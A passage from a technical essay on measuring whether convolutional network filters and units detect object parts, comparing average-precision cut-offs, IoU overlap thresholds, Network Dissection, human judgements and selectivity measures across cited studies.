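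These simulations support using AP rather than recall as the main criterion, but they don't support any particular cut-off. Coverage is still useful as a secondary measure because it separates two reasons for a low AP. The filters for a car door find most doors but are wrong too often, while those for a cat's eye or a horse's ear miss many examples even with no limit on the number of wrong boxes. If a part fails on coverage under such a lenient test, the chosen filters almost certainly include no usable detector for it.

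### How much overlap is enough?

Both counts also depend on the overlap rule, since a box contributes to recall only if its IoU with an annotated part is at least 0.4. A box the same size as the part can be shifted sideways by up to 43% of its width and still meet this threshold, compared with 33% for a threshold of 0.5. For a wheel 80 pixels wide, those shifts are 34 and 27 pixels.

This seven-pixel difference could matter a great deal. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues tested their dedicated detector on people's heads, torsos and legs. Raising the required IoU from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered its AP from 65.5 to 44.7. When they repeated the test with a rougher set of boxes, built from annotated points on the body, the same change lowered the AP from 53.6 to 21.6.

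The filter study has no results for an IoU of 0.5. If each filter combination lost ten points of AP, about half the smaller of these two drops, only the 23 parts that now exceed 40 would still exceed 30. This is a rough estimate based on three large human parts, and the loss would vary. But it suggests that the overlap rule may affect the count as much as the AP cut-off does, though the rule gets less attention because it is a detail of the method.

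The choice of 0.4 has some justification, because parts often have no clear boundary and two people might reasonably draw the box around a dog's neck or a horse's leg differently. A lenient rule also suits a study that gives the filters every advantage. But the same group required more than 0.5 when it evaluated its dedicated detectors, so the scores from the two studies are not directly comparable.

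### Is an AP of 30 high or low?

An AP of 30 is easier to interpret beside the score of a detector trained with part labels on the same parts. The closest comparison comes from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, who trained a standard detection system, Fast R-CNN, on boxes drawn around the 105 parts, then added information about the whole object to improve it. The table gives the mean AP of these detectors with box regression, alongside that of the filter combinations, which come from a network trained without part labels.

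| System | Part labels used to train the network | Mean AP |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, layer-5 filter combinations | no | 24.2 |
| AlexNet, appearance of the part only | yes | 24.5 |
| AlexNet, with information about the object | yes | 29.5 |
| VGG16, appearance of the part only | yes | 35.8 |
| VGG16, with information about the object | yes | 40.1 |

The filters and the AlexNet trained specifically to detect parts were tested very differently, so their scores don't show that the filters are as good. Nor does the improved AlexNet's average AP of below 30 show that 30 was a demanding standard for the filters. The trained detectors had to find parts in whole photographs they had not seen before, with an IoU above 0.5, while the filters worked on crops of familiar objects with an IoU threshold of 0.4. After the filters were trained, the researchers also used part labels to fit the regressors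 and choose the combinations.

The filter study tested its cow-head filters only on crops of cows, and that alone probably makes a large difference. Suppose a detector finds 80 of 100 cow heads and draws 40 wrong boxes in the same photographs of cows. Its precision is 67%. If it then draws another 200 wrong boxes on horses, sheep and furniture in other photographs, its precision falls to 25%, though it recognises cow heads as well as before.

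Telling a detector where the object is helps less when nothing else in the picture resembles the object. In a dataset where most photographs show one large bird, the dedicated detector located 91.9% of heads and bodies without the bird's bounding box and 92.7% with it. However, the test measured only whether the detector found the parts, and it included no pictures of other animals that could be confused with birds.

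A fair calibration would test the trained detectors and the filters on the same crops of the same photographs, with the same overlap rule. Neither paper includes this comparison. The trained detectors would very likely score higher than 24.5 under those conditions, which would make 30 look more lenient than it does in the table. Recent benchmark results on Pascal-Part-116 don't settle the matter either, because they score outlines pixel by pixel and can't be compared directly with AP for boxes.

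Parts are also harder to detect than whole objects. Without box regression, the basic AlexNet version of Fast R-CNN has a mean AP of 48.5 for objects but 22.1 for parts, so a cut-off that would be easy to meet for a car may be reasonable for its door.

A system that represents parts well can still have a low AP. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues trained DeepLab, a network that labels every pixel, on the outlines of all 105 parts and drew a box around each connected region in its output. On a subset of parts, including the heads and limbs of people, its outlines were about as accurate as DeepLab's developers had reported, but as a box detector it had a mean AP of only 11.6. Gonzalez-Garcia explains that parts of neighbouring objects often merged into one region, and so into one box. Every box also had a score of 1, so the boxes could not be ranked. The AP therefore depended on how well the output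 suited the test as well as on how well the network represented parts. The same caution applies to filters, because the researchers had to convert their activations into boxes before scoring them.

### A curve or a cut-off?

A full precision-recall curve shows that the filters find most car doors but also respond to many things that aren't doors, without forcing the car door into one category or the other. Readers can then judge whether the filters are good enough for their purpose. Someone building a part detector from them may tolerate false positives that a later stage can remove, but someone who wants to explain the network by saying "this filter detects doors" needs high precision, because otherwise the filter will usually be responding to something else.

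Curves also make chance differences easier to recognise. Human hair and the horse's head are 2.9 points apart in AP, but nobody comparing their curves would conclude that the network had learned one part and not the other. The thesis plots curves for six parts, each with the three best single filters and the combination. In these plots, combining filters improves precision among the highest-ranked boxes and extends recall.

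But 105 curves are hard to take in, and they don't directly show whether parts emerge. The mean AP is a poor substitute because a few large parts raise it a lot. The mean for the filter combinations is 24.2, yet more than half of the parts score below 20. A count of the parts that score above a cut-off is easier to understand, and it allows a quick comparison between networks if the cut-off is the same for all of them. If researchers announce the cut-off before seeing the results, they also can't choose the one that best supports their conclusion.

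The table of counts at several cut-offs is a practical compromise, since it takes up four lines and shows how the choice of cut-off affects the count. It is more informative with a baseline beside it, as the first-layer scores show. Even the most complete set of curves would still depend on earlier choices about how much a box must overlap a wheel to count as correct and which parts to draw curves for.

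## How does a pixel-overlap threshold decide which units detect parts?

The counts in the previous section depend on boxes, whereas Network Dissection, another widely used method, compares a unit's activations with outlined parts pixel by pixel. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) designed it to label every unit of a convolutional layer automatically. They count a unit as a detector of a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of the unit's activated pixels and the concept's outlined pixels exceeds 0.04.

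The 0.04 threshold is a tenth of the 0.4 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues required, but the two aren't comparable. The 0.4 threshold decides whether a single detection is correct, based on one box and one annotated part, whereas 0.04 decides whether the unit is a detector, based on the pixels of thousands of photographs added together.

### From activations to a label

The method needs photographs in which people have marked many kinds of things. Bau and colleagues merged five datasets into one called Broden. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, and has 234 labels for parts. The part labels come from PASCAL-Part and from ADE, a dataset of annotated scenes. Each part label appears in 854 images on average.

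When Bau and colleagues merged the datasets, they ignored positions such as "left" and gave the same part of different objects a single label. For example, a pixel on the left front leg of a black cat has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black". All wheels therefore belong to one concept, whereas the list of 105 parts has four separate entries for wheels.

The scoring of a unit has five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and collect the unit's feature maps.
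2. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all the images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the outlines, filling in the new pixels by interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map reaches the activation level. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
5. For each concept, count the pixels that belong to both the mask and the concept, and divide by the number that belong to either.

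Each unit has its own activation level, so a unit with generally high activations has no advantage over the others. In step 5 the counts are totals over the images, added up before the division:

IoU = Σ |mask ∩ concept| / Σ |mask ∪ concept|

A wheel that fills 10,000 pixels therefore affects the score as much as 100 wheels of 100 pixels each.

A unit may score above 0.04 for several concepts, but Bau and colleagues keep only the label with the highest score. If a unit scores 0.09 for cars and 0.08 for wheels, it counts as a car detector, and the layer has a wheel detector only if another unit gets that label. To summarise a layer, they count the different labels among its units, which they call unique detectors, so ten wheel units add only one to the total.

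The count also leaves out parts that only a group of units can detect. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, lists this among the method's biases. The omission could matter a good deal for parts, since 11 of the 34 that pass on average precision (AP) do so only when filters are combined.

### The parts in VGG-16

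The best-known part counts from this method come from Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*. They examined a VGG-16 network trained to sort photographs into 365 types of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. The number of parts was highest two layers earlier, at 25, but units there matched only 28 kinds of object.

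The threshold was still 0.04, but each unit's mask now covered the 1% of positions where it was most active, twice as many as in 2017. The outlines now came from a segmentation network, which labels every pixel automatically, instead of from people. That network's mean IoU on parts was only 28.8%, so a unit's score could fall because its mask differed from a faulty outline, or rise because its mask contained the same error.

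Bau, Zhu and colleagues also added the top, bottom, left and right half of every object to the list of parts. With 335 kinds of object, these halves would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 part labels. Some of the 22 or 25 "parts" may therefore be unnamed regions, such as the upper half of an object. Neither count is directly comparable with the 34 of 105 parts in AlexNet.

### What does an overlap of 0.04 mean?

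An IoU is easier to judge once it is split into precision and recall. Here precision is the share of the unit's mask that lies on the concept, and recall is the share of the concept that the mask covers. Let M be the number of pixels in the mask, C the number in the concept and I the number they share. Precision is then I/M, recall is I/C, and the area that the two cover together is M + C − I. Dividing this area by I gives

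1/IoU = 1/precision + 1/recall − 1

At the threshold, 1/IoU is 25, so the reciprocals of precision and recall must add up to 26. Many combinations satisfy this.

| Pixel precision | Pixel recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 4.2% |
| 20% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 6.3% |
| 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 16.7% |
| 4% | 100% |

Suppose wheels cover 250,000 pixels in a set of photographs and a unit's mask is the same size. The unit counts as a wheel detector if a little over 19,000 pixels of its mask lie on wheels. The rest of the mask, about 92%, can lie on anything else.

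Some of those pixels may not be false alarms, because a feature map is so coarse that the mask often spills over the edges of a small part. If a wheel is 20 by 20 pixels and the unit marks a 50 by 50 square around it, recall is 100% but precision is only 16%. In the box test, a regressor would have shrunk the square to fit. Network Dissection has no such correction and treats a pixel just outside the tyre the same as a pixel in the sky.

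The same score can therefore describe very different units. For example, a unit with 50% precision and 4.2% recall and a unit with 5% precision and 17% recall both just pass the threshold. The first might respond accurately to a single kind of wheel and not to others. The second would detect more of the wheels but would usually be responding to something else.

### Why the size of the part matters

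The activation level limits the possible IoU scores. If a mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and a concept covers 5%, even a mask that lies entirely on the concept covers only a tenth of it, so the IoU can't exceed 0.10. With a mask this size, a concept that covers more than 12.5% of the pixels can't reach 0.04. Neither can one that covers less than 0.02%, because most of the mask lies outside it.

The next table shows how the same threshold affects concepts of different sizes. The random mask in the third column covers 0.5% of the pixels and is unrelated to the concept.

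| Concept's share of the pixels | Highest possible IoU | IoU of a random mask | Precision at an IoU of 0.04 | Recall at an IoU of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.001 | 4.6% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.003 | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 1% | 0.50 | 0.003 | 11.5% | 5.8% |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.005 | 42% | 4.2% |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.005 | 81% | 4.0% |

A unit needs four fifths of its mask on the concept to reach the 0.04 threshold when the concept covers 10% of the pixels. When the concept covers 0.1%, more than 95% of the mask can fall outside it. Parts are smaller than the objects they belong to, so a unit can usually get a part label with lower precision than it would need for the label of the whole object.

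Even so, an IoU of 0.04 is well above chance. A random mask would have a precision of 0.1% on the smallest concept in the table, so a unit with a precision of 4.6% does 46 times better. For the concept that covers 5% of pixels, the threshold is about nine times the IoU of a random mask. These comparisons somewhat overstate the margin over chance, because each unit receives the best of more than a thousand labels, and the best of many chance scores is higher than the average. But they suggest that a unit above 0.04 usually has some real connection with its label, even if the unit is far from reliable.

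All these limits are approximate because the activation level is set across all of Broden, while the sums for a part include only images with at least one part label. A wheel unit probably responds more often in those images than in close-ups of fabric, so its mask may cover more than 0.5% of their pixels. The restriction also leaves some errors out of the score. If the unit responds to spiral patterns in a texture photograph that has no part labels, its score for wheels doesn't fall.

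Changing the activation level changes the range of concept sizes that can pass the overlap threshold. At the 1% level used for VGG-16, a concept can pass only if it covers between 0.04% and 25% of the pixels. In their longer account, Zhou and colleagues defend the 0.5% level by comparing it with others. They find that a tighter level misses some objects, while a looser one gives more units general labels such as colours and textures. Two of their units respond selectively to paintings and horses at the 0.5% level, but at looser levels the best label for both is the colour brown.

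It isn't obvious which of those labels is correct, because "horse" describes the unit's strongest activations and "brown" describes a wider range of them. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, call the usual activation threshold arbitrary and likewise find that changing it favours some categories of label over others. Any count of part detectors therefore depends on two thresholds, one that turns a unit's activations into a mask and another that determines whether the mask overlaps a labelled part enough for the unit to count as a detector.

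### A stable order and an unexplained number

Bau and colleagues give no argument for 0.04 in particular. They defend it by saying that a different threshold would change the number of detectors in every network but "relative orderings remain stable". In their comparison, ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes had more than those trained on ImageNet's objects.

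In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, a philosophical review of what networks learn, Freiesleben (2023) calls the threshold "surprisingly low" and complains that nobody has explained it. He points out that even the best units shown in the 2017 paper have an IoU of only about 30%, and that in ResNet only a small fraction of the units exceed 4% and about three quarters of the concepts match no unit. He concludes that the evidence for human concepts in single units is very weak, partly because overlap doesn't show whether the network uses a unit in the way its label suggests.

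His summary of the threshold as "highlighting the same regions in 4% of cases" is too harsh in one respect, because IoU measures pixel overlap, not a share of cases. A unit at this threshold can have 50% precision, and for a concept that covers 5% of the pixels it needs at least 42% to pass. A maximum IoU of 30% also looks less poor given that the mask is too small for many large concepts to score above 10%. The criticism is much stronger for small parts, where a unit can pass with more than nine tenths of its mask outside the part.

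The defence and the criticism mostly concern different claims. If networks keep the same order at every threshold, that supports comparisons, such as the claim that ResNet has more detectors than AlexNet. It also supports Bau and colleagues' finding that randomly rotating a layer's activations removed 80% of its unique detectors. Freiesleben's criticism applies to absolute claims, such as "this unit detects wheels" or "22 parts have a detector". A stable order doesn't answer that criticism, because four networks could keep their order without containing a single reliable detector.

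The defence also applies to fewer comparisons than it may seem to. ResNet has the most unique detectors, but its last layer has four times as many units as VGG-16's. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the total units, VGG ranked first. They keep the total count because it better reflects the variety of concepts, though they acknowledge it may favour large networks.

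Even if the ranking of networks stays the same across thresholds, the ranking of layers or categories may not. The VGG-16 study places the peak for parts two layers before the end, based on a count of 25 parts against 22. A different threshold could easily reverse that difference. The gap between 22 parts and 51 kinds of object is larger, but some of it may come from the measurement, because the threshold treats small and large concepts so differently.

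IoU alone doesn't establish how well a unit detects an object or part. One VGG-16 unit has an IoU of only 9.0% with aeroplanes. Bau, Zhu and colleagues used the unit's highest activation in each image to separate ImageNet's aeroplane pictures from pictures of other things. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on the two groups, was 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%. The unit is therefore useful for recognising that an aeroplane is present, though it is a poor guide to the aeroplane's outline. Their paper describes no such test for the part units.

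Bau and colleagues also compared their automatic labels with people's judgement. People could interpret 194 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. Raters saw 15 highlighted images for each of these units and accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that other people had written. Only 16 of the 194 were part units, and for these the raters accepted 75% of the automatic labels and 88% of the human ones. The automatic labels are therefore usually sensible, but these results can't justify the 0.04 threshold, because the raters saw only the strongest activations and the results don't separate units above the threshold from those below it.

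### When overlap and average precision disagree

Switching measures can change which units pass, even if the number that pass stays the same. In their 2015 study of networks trained on scenes, Zhou and colleagues published both an overlap score and an AP for each of eight units that respond to objects. The table adds whether each unit passes Network Dissection's overlap threshold of 0.04 and the AP threshold of 30 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used.

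| Object | IoU | AP | IoU above 0.04 | AP above 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | 0.246 | 81.1 | yes | yes |
| Building | 0.146 | 47.2 | yes | yes |
| Mountain | 0.113 | 47.6 | yes | yes |
| Sofa | 0.108 | 36.2 | yes | yes |
| Fireplace | 0.053 | 22.9 | yes | no |
| Wardrobe | 0.042 | 12.7 | yes | no |
| Billiard table | 0.032 | 42.6 | no | yes |
| Washing machine | 0.032 | 34.4 | no | yes |

Six units pass on each measure, but they aren't the same six. The billiard-table unit fails on overlap and the wardrobe unit passes, even though the billiard-table unit's AP is more than three times as high.

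AP and IoU can disagree because AP depends on ranking and IoU depends on area. A unit that responded only to the round door of a washing machine could rank washing machines above almost everything else while covering a small part of each one. A unit that responded to large areas of wooden furniture could cover enough wardrobe pixels to pass the overlap threshold and still rank many other things above wardrobes. The published scores are not enough to determine whether this happened.

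The eight units are illustrations, not a representative sample, and the 2015 study drew its regions differently from Network Dissection. The two measures agree on the best units, such as the one for beds, but disagree near the thresholds, where many part detectors are. If one study reports 22 parts and another 34, the difference could come from the measure as well as the network.

### Which measures notice a wrong label?

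The measure itself may be unsuitable, whatever the threshold. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, compares 18 measures and includes the simulations that supported AP over recall. The researchers removed correct labels from a concept, which makes it too narrow, or added false ones, which makes it too broad, and checked whether each measure's score fell.

They ran the tests on simulated units and on real ones from eight settings, which included both image and language networks. To pass, a measure had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of the units in every test. Five measures did:

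- IoU
- the F1 score, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall
- correlation
- cosine similarity
- the area under the precision-recall curve

The other measures mostly fail on rare concepts. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 100,000 images and a unit responds to exactly those 10. If someone adds the label to 10 wrong images, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy falls only from 100% to 99.99%, because almost every image still has neither the label nor a response from the unit. Parts are similarly rare when we count pixels, so accuracy would be a particularly bad choice for them.

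IoU did less well in another comparison, which used units whose function is already known, such as the output neuron for a class. The researchers checked whether each measure scored the correct label above the wrong ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect, correlation averaged 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87 and the area under the precision-recall curve 0.84. IoU and F1 both averaged 0.81, since they always rank labels in the same order. The researchers suggest that IoU loses information by reducing activations to on or off, and that no single activation level suits every unit.

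These results support using IoU to choose between labels for a unit. But as with AP, they don't justify any particular threshold, because the tests measure only whether a better label scores higher.

### Fixed thresholds and their replacements

Researchers still use a threshold of 0.04. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) applies it to weighted combinations of units in ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet-152. The combinations match 269 concepts, including 165 scenes, 66 objects and 11 parts. Because the threshold affects concepts differently depending on their size, these counts alone don't show that the network has much less information about parts.

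A fixed threshold can also affect comparisons between networks. In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) labelled the units of four vision transformers, which are image networks that divide a picture into patches and can combine information from all the patches in every layer. They used CLIP-Dissect, a method that needs no outlines. It takes the images that most strongly activate a unit and uses a separate model, trained to match pictures with text, to find the word that fits them best.

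CLIP-Dissect suggested a minimum similarity score of 0.16, based on a study with human raters. Dorszewski and colleagues instead accepted units that scored above the mean for their layer. This mean was about 0.17 in three of the networks but 0.21 in DINOv2, which learned from photographs without labels. They report that with a fixed threshold, DINOv2 would have stood out as having more concepts.

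With the layer's mean as the threshold, an average layer had between 309 and 331 labelled units out of 768 in all four networks. The counts are similar largely because a threshold set at the mean rises whenever the scores do. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that such a threshold could hide a real difference in how easily people can interpret the networks. The choice of threshold here affects the comparison between networks, which is the kind of claim that Bau and colleagues' defence was meant to protect. The mix of categories, however, would have been the same with either threshold.

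Neither version of the test could identify a part detector in the sense used for AlexNet. CLIP-Dissect scores whole images, so it doesn't show where a unit responds, and the study's categories include objects and textures but not parts. Its score is also a variant of a measure that had mixed results in tests by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng. In those tests, the measure often didn't fall when the label became too broad.

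*ConceptTracer* (2026) uses a test of statistical significance instead of a fixed score. It describes a tool for exploring links between units and concepts that, by default, displays only links significant at the 0.05 level. To pass, a link only has to be stronger than chance would be likely to produce, which is a much weaker requirement than reliable detection. Testing many combinations can also produce many false links. Testing 512 units against 234 part labels would involve nearly 120,000 pairs, and about 6,000 would pass by chance if none of the links were real and the threshold wasn't corrected for the number of tests.

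*Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) reduces this problem by proposing concepts on 70% of the images and testing them on the other 30%. The test compares a unit's activations on images with and without the concept. The study also reports Cliff's delta, which reflects how often an image with the concept has a higher activation than one without it. Cliff's delta is important because even a trivial difference can be statistically significant when there are enough images.

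*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) combines a fixed threshold with a significance test. A unit's label passes the threshold if at least 80% of new images of the concept activate the unit, and 32 of 64 units pass. Of these, 29 also respond significantly more strongly to the concept than to other images. The 80% rule has the same weakness as instance coverage, since it doesn't count responses to other images. A unit labelled "field" passes because 94% of field images activate it, although 75% of other images also do.

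Another approach is to set the threshold with a control. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) compares trained networks with one that has random weights, a control that the study of the 105 parts lacked. It scores features by how consistently they respond to one concept. Depending on the settings, scores range from 0.038 to 0.202 for the random network, from 0.356 to 0.714 for DINOv3 (a successor to DINOv2), and from 0.036 to 0.394 for BiomedParse, another trained network. With some settings, then, BiomedParse does no better than random weights. A similar control for Network Dissection could give each part its own threshold, which would account for the effect of size.

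*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) compares outlined concepts with features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a larger set of features. Most of these features are zero at any one time, so researchers can treat every value above zero as a response instead of choosing an activation cutoff such as the top 0.5%. The paper measures the match with the F1 score, and an IoU of 0.04 corresponds to an F1 of 0.077. Anyone counting detectors must still decide what score is high enough.

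*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) applies its threshold earlier, before labeling units. It first selects units whose 99th-percentile activation is far above their median, as measured by the ratio of the two. It then proposes a concept for each unit, generates new pictures of the concept and measures how often they activate the unit. This tests each label on images that weren't used to choose it, but researchers still have to choose the minimum ratio. Testing a unit on generated pictures of wheels also doesn't measure how often it responds to other things.

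Another option is to keep IoU but report it with other measures. La Rosa and colleagues recommend including the pixel precision and recall of each label, and they cover the full range of a unit's activations instead of only the top 0.5%. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) follows this practice and compares outlines from different sources. For one range of activations, the mean IoU is 0.077 with human annotations and 0.276 with outlines from one of the segmentation models. Recall is almost the same, at 36% and 37%, but precision rises from 9% to 52%. The labels change along with the outlines, so the second set is not necessarily more accurate. But the difference between the two mean IoUs is about five times the 0.04 threshold.

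## Why do the strongest activations make filters look like better detectors than they are?

Most claims about what a filter detects begin with the images that activate it most. Zeiler and Fergus showed nine per filter, and Network Dissection usually uses only the top 0.5% of activations. Agrawal, Girshick and Malik (2014), in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition*, objected that this leaves most of a filter's behaviour unknown. If a filter's ten strongest images are all cats, we don't know how it responds to other cats, or what else activates it almost as strongly.

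Agrawal and colleagues looked for artificial "grandmother cells" in AlexNet. In neuroscience, a grandmother cell is a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one specific thing, such as the face of one's grandmother. A grandmother cell for cats would respond strongly to every cat and to nothing else, so it would have both high recall and high precision. The researchers took the 256 filters in AlexNet's fifth layer, reduced each feature map to its highest activation, and computed how well that value separated one class of object from the others. Only a few classes, such as bicycles, people, cars and cats, had filters that came close to being grandmother cells. For most classes, precision dropped sharply even at modest recall.

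### Why the top of the ranking is unrepresentative

A filter can be a weak detector even if the images that activate it most strongly all show the right object. In a hypothetical set of a million photographs, 10,000 show a wheel. A filter's activation averages 0 for photographs without a wheel and 2 for those with one. In both groups the values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 (ignoring the step that replaces negative values with zero). The table shows the results at different thresholds.

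| Activation must exceed | Wheel photographs above it (recall) | Other photographs above it | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13% | 0.00003% | 98% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 0.003% | 88% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 18% |
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 5% |

The filter's activation exceeds 5 in about 14 photographs, nearly all of which show a wheel. The ten strongest activations therefore make the filter look like a wheel detector, but at an activation threshold low enough to find half the wheels, more than four out of five detections are wrong. The filter's average precision (AP) is about 27, below the threshold of 30 that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used.

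This happens because the two curves fall at different rates. A photograph with a wheel is about 7 times as likely as one without to produce an activation of 2, but about 3,000 times as likely to produce an activation of 5. Because photographs without wheels are 99 times as common, they still account for most activations of 2, but very few activations of 5.

Real activations don't follow such simple curves, and the strongest ones can also make a filter look like a worse detector than it is. If a filter responds moderately to wheels but extremely strongly to some rare pattern, its top images may contain no wheels.

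### What human judges agreed on

Zhou and colleagues were among the first to quantify the visual inspection of units. They hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them the 60 images that most strongly activated a unit, with the region responsible for the activation marked. The workers named the theme, flagged any images that didn't fit it, and sorted the theme into one of six groups that ranged from simple colours to whole scenes. To check that the workers were paying attention, the researchers added three images that the workers had to reject before submitting their answers.

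A unit's precision was the share of images that fitted its theme, and about 60% of the units in each layer scored above 75%. In the last convolutional stage of the network trained on scenes, a unit labelled "legs" scored 96% and one labelled "lamps" scored 84%, while a "pool table" unit scored 70% and failed to meet the 75% threshold. The network trained on ImageNet's objects had more part units than the scene network, and most of all around its fourth layer.

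This is precision at an extremely strict threshold. If the 60 images came from the collection of about 200,000 that the study used elsewhere, they make up 0.03% of it. The workers also chose the label after seeing the images, then judged the same images against it. A broad label such as "furniture" would fit more of them than "armchair", and precision doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* found this failure, among others, in its simulations.

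Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ran a similar test on the 256 layer-5 filters of their fine-tuned AlexNet, mainly to find filters for parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't include. For each filter, they showed the judge the ten images with the highest activations within one object class, such as cars, and shaded everything except the activated regions. The judge decided whether those regions covered the same concept in at least seven of the ten images. If so, the judge classified the concept as a semantic part, background or something else, and typed its name.

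With 16 object classes, this made 4,096 questions. Two expert judges divided the classes between them, and each also did one of the other's classes, which showed that they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time. The results, averaged over the classes, were:

| What the filter's ten images had in common | Share of filters |
|---|---|
| A semantic part | 7% |
| Background, such as grass or road | 3% |
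| Something else, such as a colour or half of a part | 10% |
| Nothing the judge could identify | 78% |

Only about 20% of filters therefore matched any concept, compared with the 60% of units that passed in the earlier study. The networks and judges differed, but the choice of images probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues took each unit's strongest images from a mixed collection, whereas Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues took the strongest within a single class. The ten car images that most strongly activate a dog-face filter may have nothing in common. The 78% is an average of judgments made within single classes, so it doesn't mean that 78% of the filters respond to nothing recognisable in any class. Zhou and colleagues also asked workers to name a theme, while the expert judges could answer that there wasn't one.

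Looking at one class at a time can also make a filter seem more specific than it is. One filter responded to wheels in images of cars, legs in images of cows and paws in images of cats. In each set of ten images, it looks like a detector of a single part. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that it may respond to a more abstract pattern that people don't recognise.

### Why judges found 59 parts and AP found 34

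Although so few filters matched a part, the judges' answers covered 59 of the 105 annotated parts, compared with the 34 that pass on AP. The two tests agree on 24 parts. Another 35 pass only with the judges, 10 pass only on AP, and 36 pass neither test. (These counts may be off by one, because the ten include the aeroplane's stern, whose published AP is below 30.)

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues attribute the higher number of part detectors in the human test to its use of only the ten images that activate each filter most strongly. In those images, the activated region only has to look as if it covers the part. Their AP test covers every example of a part, penalises false positives and requires a box that overlaps the part sufficiently. PASCAL-Part has 3,627 training examples of human heads, so a filter could pass the human test as a head detector after responding to seven of them, about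 0.2%.

Luck may also have added a few parts to the count. If a filter's strong activations fall on a part only half the time, they still have a 17% chance of doing so in at least seven of ten images. The judges looked at 256 filters for each class, and a part presumably counted if just one filter succeeded.

Most of the ten parts that the judges didn't name are parts that people wouldn't naturally name. Four are animal torsos, for which the judges preferred more local terms such as "belly" and "back". Another four are views of vehicles, such as the left side of a bus, and the other two are the aeroplane's stern and the body of a bottle. Torsos and bottle bodies are also among the parts that a first-layer filter can locate with a regressor's help, so the judges' answers fit the suspicion that these parts owe much of their AP to their size and position.

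The judges also named 29 parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't annotate, although the published list contains only 28. They include the spokes and hub of a bicycle wheel, the neck of a bottle, the grill of a car and the windows of a train. Nine belong to bicycles and bottles, and most of these are pieces of a larger annotated part, the wheel or the bottle's body. Researchers can't use an AP test to find filters for such parts without new annotations. The human test sets a lower standard, but it can suggest labels that researchers could then test on all the images.

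### One butterfly unit and 721,536 photographs

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared the images that activated each unit most strongly with the rest. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly, and recorded the activations of about 5,200 units in the last convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

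One of the most impressive units is fc6.1199, unit 1199 of the first fully connected layer. Of the 60 images that activate it most strongly, 59 show monarch butterflies, so it counts as a monarch detector under the 75% rule of Zhou and colleagues. But those 59 are less than 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection.

*Selectivity metrics provide misleading estimates of the selectivity of single units*, an earlier conference paper by the same group (Gale, Blything and colleagues, 2019), reports that 95 of the unit's top 100 images are monarchs. Precision therefore falls from 59 of the top 60 images to 36 of the next 40, or 90%.

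To find the threshold that best separates monarchs from everything else, the researchers used a measure called informedness:

informedness = recall − false-positive rate

The false-positive rate is the share of all non-monarch images that exceed the threshold. Informedness is 0 for a unit that responds at random and 1 for a perfect detector. The unit fc6.1199 reaches a maximum informedness of 0.82, but the researchers report that more than 99% of the images above the threshold that gives this value are not monarchs.

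| Images treated as detections | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 98% | 4.8% |
| Top 100 | 95% | 7.7% |
| All above the threshold with the highest informedness | about 1% | 82 to 94% |

The figure of 99% seems slightly too high, though the difference doesn't affect the conclusion. The unit's activation is zero for 72 monarchs, so its recall can't exceed 94.2% at any threshold above zero. With an informedness of 0.82, its false-positive rate then can't exceed 12.2%. At those limits, the unit would detect 1,169 monarchs and about 88,000 other images, so at most 98.7% of its detections are wrong.

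Gale and colleagues call this percentage the false alarm rate. In their results, it is the share of detections that are wrong (1 minus precision), not the false-positive rate, which the term often means. For this unit, about 99% of detections are wrong, but the false-positive rate is at most about 12%.

The researchers' examples of monarchs with zero activation are easy to recognise, and AlexNet classified all of them correctly. Zero is also the unit's most common activation for monarchs, although the average is 39 and the maximum is 95. AlexNet can evidently recognise a monarch without this unit responding.

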